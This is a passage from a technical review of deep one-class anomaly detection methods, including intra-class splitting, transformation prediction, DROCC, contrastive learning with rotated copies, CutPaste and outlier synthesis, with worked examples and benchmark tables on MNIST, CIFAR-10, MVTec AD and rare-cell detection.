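The closeness-only baseline pulled all 4,000 images together. The full method pulled only the 3,600 typical ones together and also pushed the other 400 away. The gain could therefore come from no longer pulling the 400 in or from pushing them away.

Excluding the atypical images from the closeness loss could help a lot, even without a dispersion loss. Suppose a factory has images of ten good cables, and in one of them a reflection looks like 1 mm of bare wire. The network's feature for bare wire is *b* times the measured length, so it is *b* for that cable and 0 for the other nine. Nine of the 45 pairs contain the odd cable, so the average distance in this feature is 0.2*b*. Applying the closeness loss to all ten cables drives *b* towards zero and produces map A, where the damage is invisible. If the closeness loss skips the odd cable,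 this feature adds nothing to the loss at any value of *b*, and a cable with 3 mm of bare wire stays 3*b* away from the typical ones. A dispersion loss would also increase *b*.

Schlachter and colleagues varied the dispersion weights, keeping $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ equal. Averaging their per-class results gives the following balanced accuracies in percent.

| Dispersion weight | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
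|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 60.5 |
| 0.00001 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 60.6 |
| 0.001 | 91.1 | 87.8 | 60.4 |
| 0.1 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 60.6 |

No average score changes by more than 0.3 points as the dispersion weight varies between 0.0000001 and 0.001. At the smallest weight, the dispersion terms in the worked example are less than 0.0002% of the closeness term, yet the method still scores 6.3 points higher than closeness alone on MNIST. This suggests that most of the gain comes from exempting the atypical images from the closeness loss. However, the tested weights do not include zero, and even a very weak push might affect these images, since only the reconstruction loss competes with it. At a weight of 0.1, dispersion outweighs closeness in the worked example, and the MNIST scores fall almost to the level of the closeness-only baseline.

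Some independent support comes from networks that classify several labelled classes. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected unfamiliar images better partway through training than at the end. In one run, detection was best around epoch 60. After that, the network kept getting better at classifying new CIFAR-10 images, but it also became more confident about images from other datasets. The training images it still misclassified at epoch 60 and learned to fit later mostly looked atypical.

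Zhu and colleagues then made trained networks forget such images. They switched off a random part of the weights, which mainly damages the network's predictions on atypical images, and recorded the resulting training loss. They fine-tuned the full network until its loss rose to that level. Detection improved across a range of tests. This shows that forcing a network to treat atypical images as ordinary members of their class can damage detection, even if nothing pushes those images away. It doesn't test intra-class splitting directly, because the networks learned class labels instead of compact features.

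### A version without a separate classifier

In 2019 Schlachter and colleagues replaced the OC-SVM with a network whose output on a new image is the anomaly score. They split the normal images in the same way, then trained the network to output 0 for typical images and 1 for atypical ones.

An ordinary two-class boundary would not enclose the typical images, so Schlachter and colleagues add a small distance network, which they use only during training. It subtracts one feature vector from another and turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, written $\text{dist}(z_i,z_j)$. The target is 0 for two typical images and 1 for any other pair. Training cycles through three losses:

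$$\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}=-\frac1B\sum_i\log\big(1-\text{dist}(z_i^{\text{typ}},z_{j\ne i}^{\text{typ}})\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ic}}=-\frac1B\sum_i\big[y_i\log\hat y_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat y_i)\big],$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{disp}}=-\frac1B\sum_i\log \text{dist}(z_i^{\text{atyp}},z_{j\ne i}^{\text{atyp}}).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label, 0 for typical and 1 for atypical, and $\hat y_i$ is the network's output. Two typical images add 2.3 to the closeness loss at a learned distance of 0.9, but only 0.1 at a distance of 0.1. Two atypical images add 0.1 to the dispersion loss at a distance of 0.9 and 2.3 at a distance of 0.1. Each loss has its own training step, and the dispersion loss is not multiplied by a tiny weight.

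It is less clear that the dispersion loss does what it is for. As Schlachter and colleagues describe it, the distance network is a single layer acting on the difference $z_i-z_j$, including its sign. If a sigmoid $\sigma$ squashes the result, the distance is $\sigma(t+b)$ for one order of the two images and $\sigma(-t+b)$ for the other, where *t* is the weighted difference and *b* is a bias. Random pairing produces both orders equally often, so a pair adds on average

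$$-\frac12\big[\log\sigma(t+b)+\log\sigma(-t+b)\big],$$

which is smallest at *t* = 0. With *b* = 0, the loss is 0.69 for two images that coincide and 1.55 for two images with *t* = 3. A network built exactly like this would pull atypical images together along the direction that matters. Taking the absolute value of the difference, or adding a hidden layer, would avoid the problem, and the actual code may do so.

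The method had the best AUROC in 23 of the 30 tasks. The table shows averages in percent over the ten choices of normal class. It includes two reduced versions of the method and a detector that directly uses the SSIM between an image and its reconstruction as the score.

| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, no splitting | 77.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 |
| Splitting, no distance network | 90.8 | 87.0 | 62.5 |
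| Splitting and distance network | 94.2 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| SSIM score alone | 89.3 | 88.4 | 56.4 |
| Deep SVDD | 94.8 | 84.8 | 64.8 |

Without splitting, the network can collapse to a single output, as AlexNet did on the normal chairs. Splitting mostly prevents this. On the two simpler datasets, though, a network trained only to separate typical from atypical images does about as well as the SSIM score that defined the two groups. On CIFAR-10 it does 6 points better, so there the network learned something the SSIM score does not contain. The distance network adds another 3 to 7 points. No version leaves out only the dispersion loss, so these results don't separate the effects of pulling typical images together and pushing atypical ones apart.

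On MNIST, Deep SVDD is slightly ahead on average, because the new method does much worse on the digits 4 (86.5% against 94.9%) and 9 (90.0% against 96.5%). On CIFAR-10, the new method is ahead by 4.5 points on average over all ten classes. Schlachter and colleagues report average improvements over Deep SVDD of 1.4% on MNIST and 11.4% on CIFAR-10, but these figures match the average relative gain over only the classes where their method won.

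### Several known classes

Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2019) next applied the idea to open-set recognition, in which a system must classify inputs from several known, labelled classes and reject everything else. *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* turns a problem with *N* known classes into an ordinary classification problem with *N* + 1 classes, where the extra class contains the atypical images from all the known ones.

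With labels available, they no longer need an autoencoder to split the data. They train an ordinary classifier on the *N* classes and score each training image by the classifier's output for its true class, or zero if the image is misclassified. They treat the lowest-scoring 10% (MNIST) or 20% (colour images) as atypical. Labelling these images "unknown" would teach the network to misclassify them, so a second output layer, used only in training, is trained to assign them to their real classes.

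They tested this by treating six randomly chosen classes of a dataset as known and the other four as unknown. In balanced accuracy, a known image counts as correct only if the network also assigns it to the right class, and a network that rejects everything gets 50%. The table gives the results in percent, and its first row is an earlier method that generates artificial images close to the known classes. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

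| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial images as the unknown class | 87.5 | 76.2 | 51.2 |
| Atypical images chosen by an autoencoder | 82.7 | 72.2 | 50.2 |
| Atypical images chosen by a classifier | 94.3 | 82.8 | 71.2 |

The last two rows use the same network and differ only in which images count as atypical. On CIFAR-10, selecting them with an autoencoder does no better than rejecting everything, while selecting them with a classifier adds 21 points. Images that confuse a classifier tend to lie between the known classes, where many unfamiliar images also fall. Images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly seem less related to unfamiliar ones. But the classifier needs several labelled classes, and one-class classification has only one.

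The benefit of the second output layer did not depend on the number of unknown classes. With CIFAR-10 classes as known and 20 to 200 classes from two other collections as unknown, balanced accuracy was 69.5% to 70.8% with the layer and 57% to 58% without it.

*Deep Open Set Recognition Using Dynamic Intra-class Splitting* (Schlachter, Liao and Yang, 2020) merges the two training runs into one. The network scores the training images itself after every epoch and splits them again, so an image can be atypical in one epoch and typical in the next. The first split is practically random because the network has learned nothing yet, but five runs from different starting weights gave similar results. Compared with splitting once, this raised balanced accuracy from 72.0% to 73.8% on CIFAR-10, hardly changed it on SVHN and lowered it slightly on MNIST.

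That paper also includes a useful control, an ordinary classifier with the same architecture that rejects any image scoring below a threshold. The threshold rejects up to 10% of the training images. Dynamic splitting beat this control by only 1.7 points on MNIST, but by 8.8 on CIFAR-10. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.0% to 82.3%, so on photographs the atypical class improved the ranking of the images as well as the position of the threshold.

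Schlachter (2021), in *Machine Learning in an Open World*, a doctoral dissertation, took up intra-class splitting again alongside automatic plausibility checks for measurement data.

### When atypical normal images resemble abnormal ones

The SSIM detector gives a direct but partial test, in the one-class case, of the central assumption that abnormal images resemble badly reconstructed normal ones. If they do, the autoencoder should reconstruct them badly too, and the SSIM score should have an AUROC well above 50%. The AUROC averages 89.3% on handwritten digits and 88.4% on clothing, but on CIFAR-10 it is below 50% for five of the ten classes: trucks (40.7%), automobiles (43.5%), frogs (44.5%), horses (47.2%) and cats (48.6%). When trucks are the normal class, the autoencoder reconstructs a random image of something else better than a random truck image about 59% of the time.

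The SSIM formula suggests why. Autoencoders tend to blur, so consider the extreme case in which the reconstruction of a window is a flat patch of the right average brightness. The variance of the reconstruction and the covariance are then both zero, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{c_2}{\sigma_x^2+c_2}.$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual value of $c_2$ is 0.0009. A smooth window with a standard deviation of 0.01, such as clear sky, scores 0.90. A textured window with a standard deviation of 0.1, such as foliage, scores 0.08. The ranking can therefore depend on how much detail an image has, regardless of what it shows. A truck in front of trees would count as atypical, and an airplane against a clear sky would count as a typical truck. Schlachter and colleagues noticed part of this problem. They describe the atypical images as harder to recognise or as having more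 redundant detail, and suggest trying other similarity measures.

Even so, the 2019 network scored between 60% and 72% on the five classes where the SSIM score fell below chance. This can't be because abnormal images were badly reconstructed, since most of them weren't. The assumption could still hold in a weaker form, because it is about features in the trained network, not SSIM. Or the network may have gained from its closeness loss, which acts on a cleaner set of images once the atypical ones are removed.

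The assumption is most plausible when normal variation and abnormality differ only in degree. A carelessly written 3 can look like an 8, and a reflection on a cable can look like a little bare wire, so learning to separate such cases from clean ones makes the network sensitive to differences that help it detect anomalies. The assumption is also plausible if the training set contains a few real anomalies by mistake, because those are likely to be among the worst-reconstructed images. Splitting would push them away from the normal examples, while ordinary closeness training would pull them in.

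The method fails when the atypical images are unusual in a way unrelated to damage. Suppose three typical good cables sit at positions 0, 8 and 16, as before, and an atypical but undamaged one sits at 48. The network's position feature is *a* times the position divided by 16. In this feature, the typical cables are on average 0.67*a* apart, and the atypical cable is on average 2.5*a* from them. Leaving out reconstruction and the common factor $1/\sqrt L$, the loss is $0.67a-2.5\beta a$, so training increases *a* for any weight *β* above 0.27. At *a* = 10, the typical cables are at 0, 5 and 10, the smallest circle around them has radius 5, and the damaged cables are 3.9 from its centre. The typical cables are now so spread out that the detector accepts the damaged ones, as under map B.

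At the published weight of 0.00001, *a* shrinks instead, as the developer wants. A tiny dispersion weight limits both the harm from a wrong assumption and the benefit from a correct one. This would be consistent with the flat scores at weights between 0.0000001 and 0.001.

A developer can look at the atypical images before training on them. A tenth of the 224 good cable images in MVTec AD is 22 images, which can be checked in a minute. If they are unusual because of lighting or position, the dispersion loss will make the features more sensitive to those differences. If they are unusual because the insulation looks slightly worn, the loss may help. The developer still can't tell from these images how a real fault would compare with them. According to the survey *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2026), checking that artificial anomalies are reasonable substitutes also remains a bottleneck. Developers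 make these anomalies by altering normal examples. Artificial anomalies at least probe the space outside the normal data, whereas atypical images lie inside it.

### The cost of pushing away real normal examples

The atypical images belong to the normal class, so a network that learns to reject them will also reject new normal images like them. The table gives results from the 2020 open-set experiments, which measured this effect. For different shares of training images labelled atypical, it shows the percentage of known-class images that the network accepted and classified correctly, and the percentage of unknown-class images that it rejected. The rejection percentages are calculated from the balanced accuracies in the paper.

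| Share labelled atypical | MNIST, known correct | MNIST, unknown rejected | CIFAR-10, known correct | CIFAR-10, unknown rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2 | 57 | 75.3 | 25 |
| 10% | 91.6 | 96 | 73.7 | 63 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 98 | 74.8 | 73 |
| 30% | 74.0 | 99 | 59.2 | 83 |
| 50% | 52.4 | 99 | 45.6 | 93 |
| 75% | 30.3 | 100 | 24.3 | 99 |

On MNIST, the network correctly classifies a share of known images close to the share of training images labelled typical. With 30% labelled atypical, it gets about 26% of new known images wrong. The splitting ratio thus works much like $\nu$ in the OC-SVM. Schlachter and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on known classes the major weakness of both versions, but regard it as tolerable in practice. Rejection improves greatly as this loss rises to about 10% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10.

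Part of the drop in performance comes only from where the threshold is set. On MNIST, the AUROC is 98.6% with 1% of images labelled atypical and 95.0% with 30%, so the ranking of the images changes little, and a looser threshold would accept many of the rejected digits. With 75% labelled atypical, the AUROC falls to 79.0%, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

Treating atypical examples as abnormal does more harm when they are a real part of the normal class. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) reviews evidence that CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain many atypical images, which look very different from the rest of their class and are statistically hard to tell from outliers or labelling errors. Networks can fit these images only by memorising their labels. Without memorising them, networks can fail completely on similar images in the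 test set. In a detector, those failures would be false alarms on rare but sound products, such as a cable in a colour that the factory makes once a month. Making a network forget atypical images can also make it a worse classifier, so Zhu and colleagues offer a variant that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns which of them to switch off for detection.

The best share also varies between datasets. In the 2019 open-set tests, MNIST did best with a smaller share than SVHN or CIFAR-10, which Schlachter and colleagues attribute to MNIST's images being more alike. *Multi-Task Learning with Dynamic Splitting for Open-Set Wireless Signal Recognition* applies the idea to identifying radio signals. It argues that the method relies too much on a preset ratio and that performance may drop sharply in a new environment. It instead perturbs the training signals and chooses a separate ratio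 for each known class.

Schlachter and colleagues reply to such criticism that every method must trade off rejecting unknown inputs against accepting known ones, and that a developer can often set the ratio from regulations or experience. This works for controlling false alarms. A factory that can re-inspect 5% of its good cables can label about 5% of the training images atypical and check the result on held-back good cables. But the ratio also affects how well the method ranks abnormal images above normal ones. On CIFAR-10, the open-set AUROC was 73.2% with 1% of images labelled atypical, 82.3% with 20% and 78.2% with 50%, and a developer needs abnormal images to find the best ratio.

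## Making artificial abnormal inputs from normal images

Intra-class splitting uses some normal images as substitutes for abnormal data, so it teaches the network to reject them. A developer can avoid this by altering normal images until they no longer belong to the class, for instance by rotating them or pasting something into them. A network that learns to tell these artificial abnormal inputs from unaltered images can't collapse, because collapse would give both groups the same features. Developers hope the network will then classify real abnormal inputs as altered too.

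In the cable example, all good cables have *v* = 0, so closeness training does not push the features to keep *v*. Suppose the developer draws 2 mm of bare wire onto a picture of a good cable, which turns (8, 0) into (8, 2). The two pictures differ only in *v*, so the network has to keep *v* to tell them apart, and training moves it towards map C. If the developer instead shifts the cable sideways by 4 mm, (8, 0) becomes (12, 0), which is also a good cable. Training on that pair makes the features more sensitive to position, which was the problem with map B.

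### Transformation prediction

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, train a network to identify which alteration was made to an image, not just detect that it was altered. Their 72 transformations combine mirroring or not, nine shifts (a quarter of the image either way, or none, along each axis) and four rotations.

1. Apply all 72 transformations to each normal image and label each result with its transformation.
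2. Train an ordinary classifier to predict the label.
3. Apply all 72 transformations to a new image and record the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label each time. If the average is low, the image is probably abnormal.

A classifier trained on dogs learns where a dog's head and legs should be. A picture of a truck has none of these cues, so the classifier guesses badly. The full method replaces the plain average in the third step with a likelihood computed from the classifier's typical outputs on normal images, but this works only slightly better.

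The method averaged 86.0% AUROC on the CIFAR-10 one-versus-rest test, about 21 points more than Deep SVDD. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, with one animal as normal and the other as abnormal, it reached 88.8%, while five other detectors averaged between 47.7% and 52.5%. Golan and El-Yaniv also gradually changed an image of a 0 to raise its score under a classifier trained on 3s. The 0 began to look like a 3, so the classifier had learned something about the shape of a 3.

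### When the normal class already contains the alteration

Flipping works only if the normal class looks different in a mirror. Golan and El-Yaniv trained a classifier to tell original images of a single MNIST digit from flipped ones, and used one other digit as abnormal. The AUROC was 95.7% with 3 as normal and 8 as abnormal, but only 64.6% with the digits swapped. A mirrored 8 is still an 8, so a classifier trained on 8s can do little better than answer 50% for every picture, including pictures of a 3. When they replaced the flip with a shift of 7 pixels, the AUROC with 8 as normal rose to 91.9%.

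The same thing happens with photographs taken from many angles. In *DROCC*, Goyal et al. (2020) added flips and 30-degree rotations to the CIFAR-10 images and reran transformation prediction. Its average AUROC over the ten classes fell from 86.0% to 69.1%, and its AUROC for deer fell from 87.8% to 65.7%.

A different problem arises when abnormal inputs have the same orientation as normal ones. Sohn and colleagues took celebrity faces without eyeglasses as normal and faces with eyeglasses as abnormal. A classifier that predicts rotations scored 51.4%, practically chance, presumably because glasses do not make a face's orientation harder to predict. Kernel density estimation on the same network's features scored 77.4%, so the features contained information about glasses that the rotation predictions did not reflect.

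### DROCC: searching for the hardest nearby point

Goyal and colleagues propose DROCC (deep robust one-class classification), which needs no list of alterations. Its network *f* outputs one number per image, which is high for normal images. For each training image, DROCC searches nearby for the artificial abnormal input with the highest output and trains the network on it.

1. Train briefly on the normal images alone, with the label "normal".
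2. For each normal image *x* in a batch, draw a random change *h*, with one entry per pixel value.
3. Compute the loss for labelling *x* + *h* abnormal, and move *h* a small step in the direction that raises this loss fastest. The altered image now looks more normal to the network.
4. If *h* is shorter than a radius *r* or longer than 2*r*, rescale it to the nearer limit. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
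5. Update the weights so that the network labels *x* normal and *x* + *h* abnormal.

Written as one objective, this is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\|\theta\|^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i),1)+\mu\max_{r\le\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|\le 2r}\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),-1)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ is the classification loss, 1 means normal and −1 abnormal, and $\mu$ sets how much the artificial inputs count.

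DROCC assumes that normal data lie on a low-dimensional surface that is almost flat over short distances, and that the training images cover this surface densely. If so, most points at distance *r* from a training image are off the surface and therefore abnormal. Good cables lie on such a surface, the line *v* = 0, but three cables don't cover it densely. With *r* = 3, the search around the cable at (0, 0) covers distances from 3 to 6, which includes the good cable at (4, 0). DROCC could therefore train the network to reject a good cable.

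Ideally, the search would stay at least *r* away from all training images, but checking every image at each step takes a lot of computation, so DROCC checks only the distance from the starting image. Goyal and colleagues report that the search does not land on normal data in practice, and they suggest lowering the weight $\mu$ if it does.

The distance is also a weak point, because a slight change in lighting can move an image farther than a visible fault does. A shell of fixed radius therefore contains images with harmless changes as well as damaged ones. Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem in a small experiment where normal points lay on a wave in two dimensions and eight more dimensions contained only noise. DROCC's boundary was as inaccurate as an OC-SVM's.

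On CIFAR-10, DROCC averaged 74.2%, about nine points more than Deep SVDD. Nearest-neighbour scoring in pixel space averaged only 59.5% but scored highest on birds and deer. Drawing *h* at random instead of searching for it lowered DROCC's average to 69.3%. When flips and rotations were added to the normal images, DROCC still averaged 71.6%, slightly ahead of transformation prediction. On MNIST, it reached about 97% for both the 3 and the 8.

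For images, Goyal and colleagues fixed the distance at exactly *r* and chose *r* separately for each class, from 8 for airplanes and automobiles to 40 for birds. They call this choice very critical, because a large *r* leaves the boundary loose and a small *r* makes the network overfit. A developer with no abnormal images to tune on has only a rule of thumb, which sets *r* to half the square root of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 this gives about 28, far from the best value for several classes.

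DROCC's main advantage is that it can be used on data with no known sensible flip or rotation. On brain-wave recordings of epileptic seizures, it scored 98.2%, compared with 94.8% for Deep SVDD.

### Contrastive learning with a single class

Contrastive learning makes two randomly altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It pulls the two versions together in feature space and pushes different images apart. For an altered image *x*, its partner *x*′ and altered versions $x_1,\dots,x_{M-1}$ of other images in the batch, the loss is

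$$-\log\frac{\exp(\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')/\tau)}{\exp(\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}\exp(\phi(x)^\top\phi(x_i)/\tau)}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the network's output, rescaled to length 1 so that it lies on a sphere, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

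This loss penalizes collapse. If all the outputs coincide, the loss is log *M*, which is 0.69 for a batch of two images. But it also pushes apart the outputs of different normal images, which is the opposite of closeness. Researchers call this class collision. For example, take two good cables, and suppose that the outputs for the two versions of each cable already coincide. With $\tau$ = 0.5, the loss is 0.69 if the two cables have the same output, 0.13 if their outputs are at right angles and 0.02 if they point in opposite directions.

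With many normal images, the outputs spread over the whole sphere. In the limit of very large batches, the term that pushes images apart is lowest when the outputs cover the sphere perfectly evenly, a property called uniformity. Sohn and colleagues point out that this leaves no empty region for abnormal inputs. For example, if eight normal images sit evenly around a circle, they are 45 degrees apart, so an abnormal input is never more than 22.5 degrees from the nearest one. New normal images can be just as far away, so this distance doesn't separate normal inputs from abnormal ones.

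Sohn and colleagues checked this with batches of 8 to 512 images. They trained with a projection head, a few extra layers at the end of the network that the detector later discards. The larger the batch, the more evenly the head's outputs covered the sphere, and detectors that used these outputs did only slightly better than chance. Across many trained networks, the logarithm of the distance from a uniform distribution correlated at 0.91 with the AUROC. Part of the remedy is to use a batch of 32 images, which worked best, and features from the layer before the head, which are much better than the head's outputs. All the scores in the table below use that earlier layer where the network has a head.

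### Making room with rotated copies

The other part of the remedy is to rotate each normal image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treat the copies as separate images, which the loss pushes away from the original and from each other. Although the trouble was that the loss pushes too many things apart, adding these copies helps because they take up space on the sphere, leaving less for the upright images. If each orientation took a quarter of a circle, for example, the upright images would be confined to one quarter, and the other three would lie away from them.

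The table gives the AUROC in percent. The method in the first row scores images using the rotation classifier's own predictions, while the other methods fit a separate one-class classifier to the features. For cats and dogs, each animal is the normal class in turn.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Cats and dogs | Faces with eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction, classifier's answers | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 51.4 |
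| Same network, density estimation | 89.3 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 77.4 |
| Rotation prediction with a projection head, density estimation | 91.3 | 95.8 | 86.4 | 69.5 |
| Plain contrastive learning, OC-SVM | 89.0 | 93.9 | 87.7 | 83.5 |
| Contrastive learning with rotated copies, OC-SVM | 92.5 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 84.5 |

On CIFAR-10, plain contrastive learning does worse than the best rotation prediction, but it does better than rotation prediction once rotated copies are added. On the eyeglasses, both contrastive versions clearly beat rotation prediction. The choice of classifier also matters there. An OC-SVM without a kernel scored 91.7% on the plain contrastive features and 88.4% on those trained with rotated copies, so the copies did not help consistently on this test.

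Rotated copies also help when normal images are scarce. When trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images of the normal class, the method with rotated copies matched a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet. Rotation prediction needed 250 images to do the same, and plain contrastive learning needed 1,000. In all these runs, the one-class classifier was still fitted to 5,000 normal images.

### CSI, and why rotated copies help

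Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) independently arrived at the same treatment of rotated copies in *CSI* (contrasting shifted instances), and added a second task, predicting the rotation. Their anomaly score starts from a measure of normality, which is the cosine similarity to the nearest training image multiplied by the length of the feature vector. The length is informative because contrastive training tends to lengthen the vectors of normal images. CSI computes this measure for all four rotations of an input, adds the rotation classifier's confidence, and averages over random crops and colour changes.

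In the CSI experiments on CIFAR-10, plain contrastive learning reached an AUROC of 87.9%. Treating rotated copies as different images raised it to 91.6%, and adding the task of predicting the rotation raised it to 94.3%. The AUROC fell to 76.5% when the network learned to treat rotated copies as the same image. Sohn and colleagues reached 93.7% by adding mirrored copies to the rotated ones, without testing several versions of each input, so much of CSI's gain is possible without its more computationally demanding score.

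Tack and colleagues attribute the gain to the rotated images acting as stand-ins for abnormal inputs. Sohn and colleagues think that the copies mainly make the normal region more compact, and two of their results favour this view. Treating mirrored copies as separate images raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 90.7%, even though a mirrored truck still looks normal. They also trained on randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images, so that rotation no longer made an image unusual. Rotation prediction fell to 60.7%, while the contrastive method with rotated copies still reached 92.4%. These results do not rule out that resemblance to abnormal inputs also helps.

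### Pasting defects into industrial images

*CutPaste* (Li, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) creates local irregularities in normal images, because rotating a whole image of a bottle does not make the bottle look cracked. It cuts a small rectangle out of a normal image, sometimes rotates it or changes its colours, and pastes it back in a random place. A network learns to tell the pasted images from the originals. The detector then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of the unaltered images and scores a new image by its distance from the mean, measured relative to the spread in each direction.

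A second version pastes a long, thin strip that resembles a scar. The best version trains the network to distinguish three groups: normal images, images with a pasted patch and images with a pasted strip. The table shows the AUROC in percent on MVTec AD for networks trained from scratch. Carpet and grid are two of the dataset's 15 product categories.

| What the network learns to recognise | Carpet | Grid | Average over 15 categories |
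|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 29.7 | 60.5 | 73.1 |
| Strips filled with a random colour | 92.7 | 74.4 | 85.0 |
| Pasted patches | 67.9 | 99.9 | 90.9 |
| Pasted strips | 94.6 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| Patches and strips as separate groups | 93.1 | 99.9 | 95.2 |

Results on a single product depend heavily on the type of pasted area. Patches work almost perfectly on the grid and poorly on carpet, where strips do much better. A developer who doesn't know which faults to expect can reasonably use both.

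Part of rotation prediction's trouble comes from using whole images, because a fault fills a much smaller share of a whole image than of a small patch. When Sohn and colleagues trained it on 32 × 32 pixel patches and scored each image by its most abnormal patch, it reached 86.3% on MVTec AD. Contrastive learning with rotated copies reached 86.5% in the same set-up.

Pasted patches do not look much like real defects. In a two-dimensional plot of the learned features, Li and colleagues found that images with pasted patches hardly overlap with real defects, yet the real defects are still separate from the normal images. They conclude that the network learned to detect irregularity in general. Such plots can distort distances, so the detection scores are better evidence.

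Pasting loses its advantage when the abnormal images show a different kind of object. On CIFAR-10, it scored 69.4% and rotation prediction scored 91.3%, although pasting scored higher on MVTec AD. Detectors that use pretrained features, such as PatchCore, have since scored higher than both methods on MVTec AD. Pasting is still useful when the developer needs to train features on the normal images themselves.

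### Generating outliers in feature space

A developer can generate outliers instead of altering images. One way is to train a generative model to produce images near the normal class, as in the method that intra-class splitting beat on open-set recognition. Newer work generates feature vectors instead of images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) does this for classifiers with several labelled classes.

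1. Find the principal components of the features of each class, and set aside the large ones, which together carry about 90% of the variance.
2. Start at the class centre and move along one of the remaining directions, or along their average. Real examples vary little there, so even a short move gives an unlikely point.
3. Measure how unusual the point is by its distance from the centre, relative to the spread in each direction. Stop somewhere between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the same measure on held-back normal examples.
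4. Train the classifier to give these points a worse score than real examples, by a margin that adapts to the batch.

The percentiles keep the outliers from being too easy to reject or too close to the normal data. Suppose map B measures bare wire with a random error of 0.1 mm, and the features of good cables are roughly Gaussian. The direction with little variance is then *v*, and the outliers are at (8, *v*), with *v* about 0.24 to 0.30 mm above or below zero. A classifier that rejects these outliers will easily reject a cable with 3 mm of bare wire.

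Karzanov and Detyniecki report that the method beats the best earlier ones when the unfamiliar images come from the same domain as the training classes, such as an unseen breed of animal. They did not test it with a single normal class, but its rule for placing outliers needs no labels, so it could in principle work in that setting too.

Outliers placed in feature space never pass through the feature extractor, so, unlike altered images, they can't train it to keep particular properties of an image. Map A discards bare wire, so even if the developer placed outliers all around the line of good cables, damaged cables would still land on that line, among the good ones. Drawing bare wire onto a picture of a good cable and running it through the network would reveal the problem.

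### A test on rare abnormal cells

One-class classifiers are well suited to finding malignant cells in a smear. A smear on a microscope slide may contain 100,000 or more healthy cells and only a handful of malignant ones. Labelling individual cells is slow, but cells from healthy patients are plentiful. *Needle in a Haystack* (Chatterjee, Basic and colleagues, April 2026) compared Deep SVDD and the contrastive method of Sohn and colleagues on this task.

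Their first dataset contains bone marrow cells that experts had labelled individually. The researchers treated lymphocytes as normal and pooled seven rare cell types as abnormal. They trained both one-class methods on 9,185 lymphocytes. They then ranked 7,873 new lymphocytes together with some abnormal cells, and counted how many of the 400 cells ranked most abnormal were actually abnormal. They chose 400 because an expert could realistically review that many.

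For comparison, they trained one classifier with the correct label for every cell and another with only group labels. The second learned from ten groups of cells and treated every cell in the five groups that contained some abnormal ones as abnormal. The share of abnormal cells in those five groups ranged from 9% down to 0.05%, and the number of abnormal cells in the test set fell with it. The table shows the average number of abnormal cells found. The column for a random order is calculated from the size of the test set.

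| Abnormal cells in the test set | Random order | Contrastive method | Deep SVDD | Group labels | Label for every cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 396 | 19 | 11 | 49 | 121 | 223 |
| 198 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 24.1 | 38.6 | 84.2 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Deep SVDD found about one abnormal cell in eight at nearly every level, roughly 2.5 times as many as a random order would. The method never trains on abnormal cells, so it is unsurprising that their rarity barely affects it. The classifier with group labels does much better than Deep SVDD when abnormal cells are common, but loses its lead once they make up 1% or less of the mixed groups. Chatterjee and colleagues note that Deep SVDD sometimes beats even the classifier with a label for every cell, but this happens only in the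 last two rows, which involve four and two abnormal cells.

The contrastive method did no better than a random order, and it did worse at the two highest levels. Chatterjee and colleagues nevertheless call it competitive when abnormal cells are extremely rare. It had beaten Deep SVDD by almost 28 points on CIFAR-10.

The alterations are a plausible reason. Chatterjee and colleagues replaced the rotations with centre crops, colour changes and two kinds of geometric distortion, and trained the network to push those copies away from the normal cells. But they also trained it to ignore random crops and colour shifts, so the two training goals partly conflicted. They say the contrastive method's results depend on how well the alterations reflect real departures from normal cells, and suggest designing alterations around staining and cell shape. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Deep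 SVDD's scores on this dataset are averaged over several training runs and slightly altered views of each cell, while Chatterjee and colleagues describe no such averaging for the contrastive method.

The second dataset consists of 28 slides of cells brushed from patients' mouths, with no labels for individual cells. Ten healthy slides were used to train the one-class methods. For each of four malignant test slides, two experts looked, in shuffled order, at the 100 cells that each method ranked as most abnormal and marked the suspicious ones.

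- Deep SVDD: the cytologist marked 31 cells in total and the cytotechnologist 137.
- Contrastive method: 29 and 102.
- Classifier with slide labels: 40 and 150.

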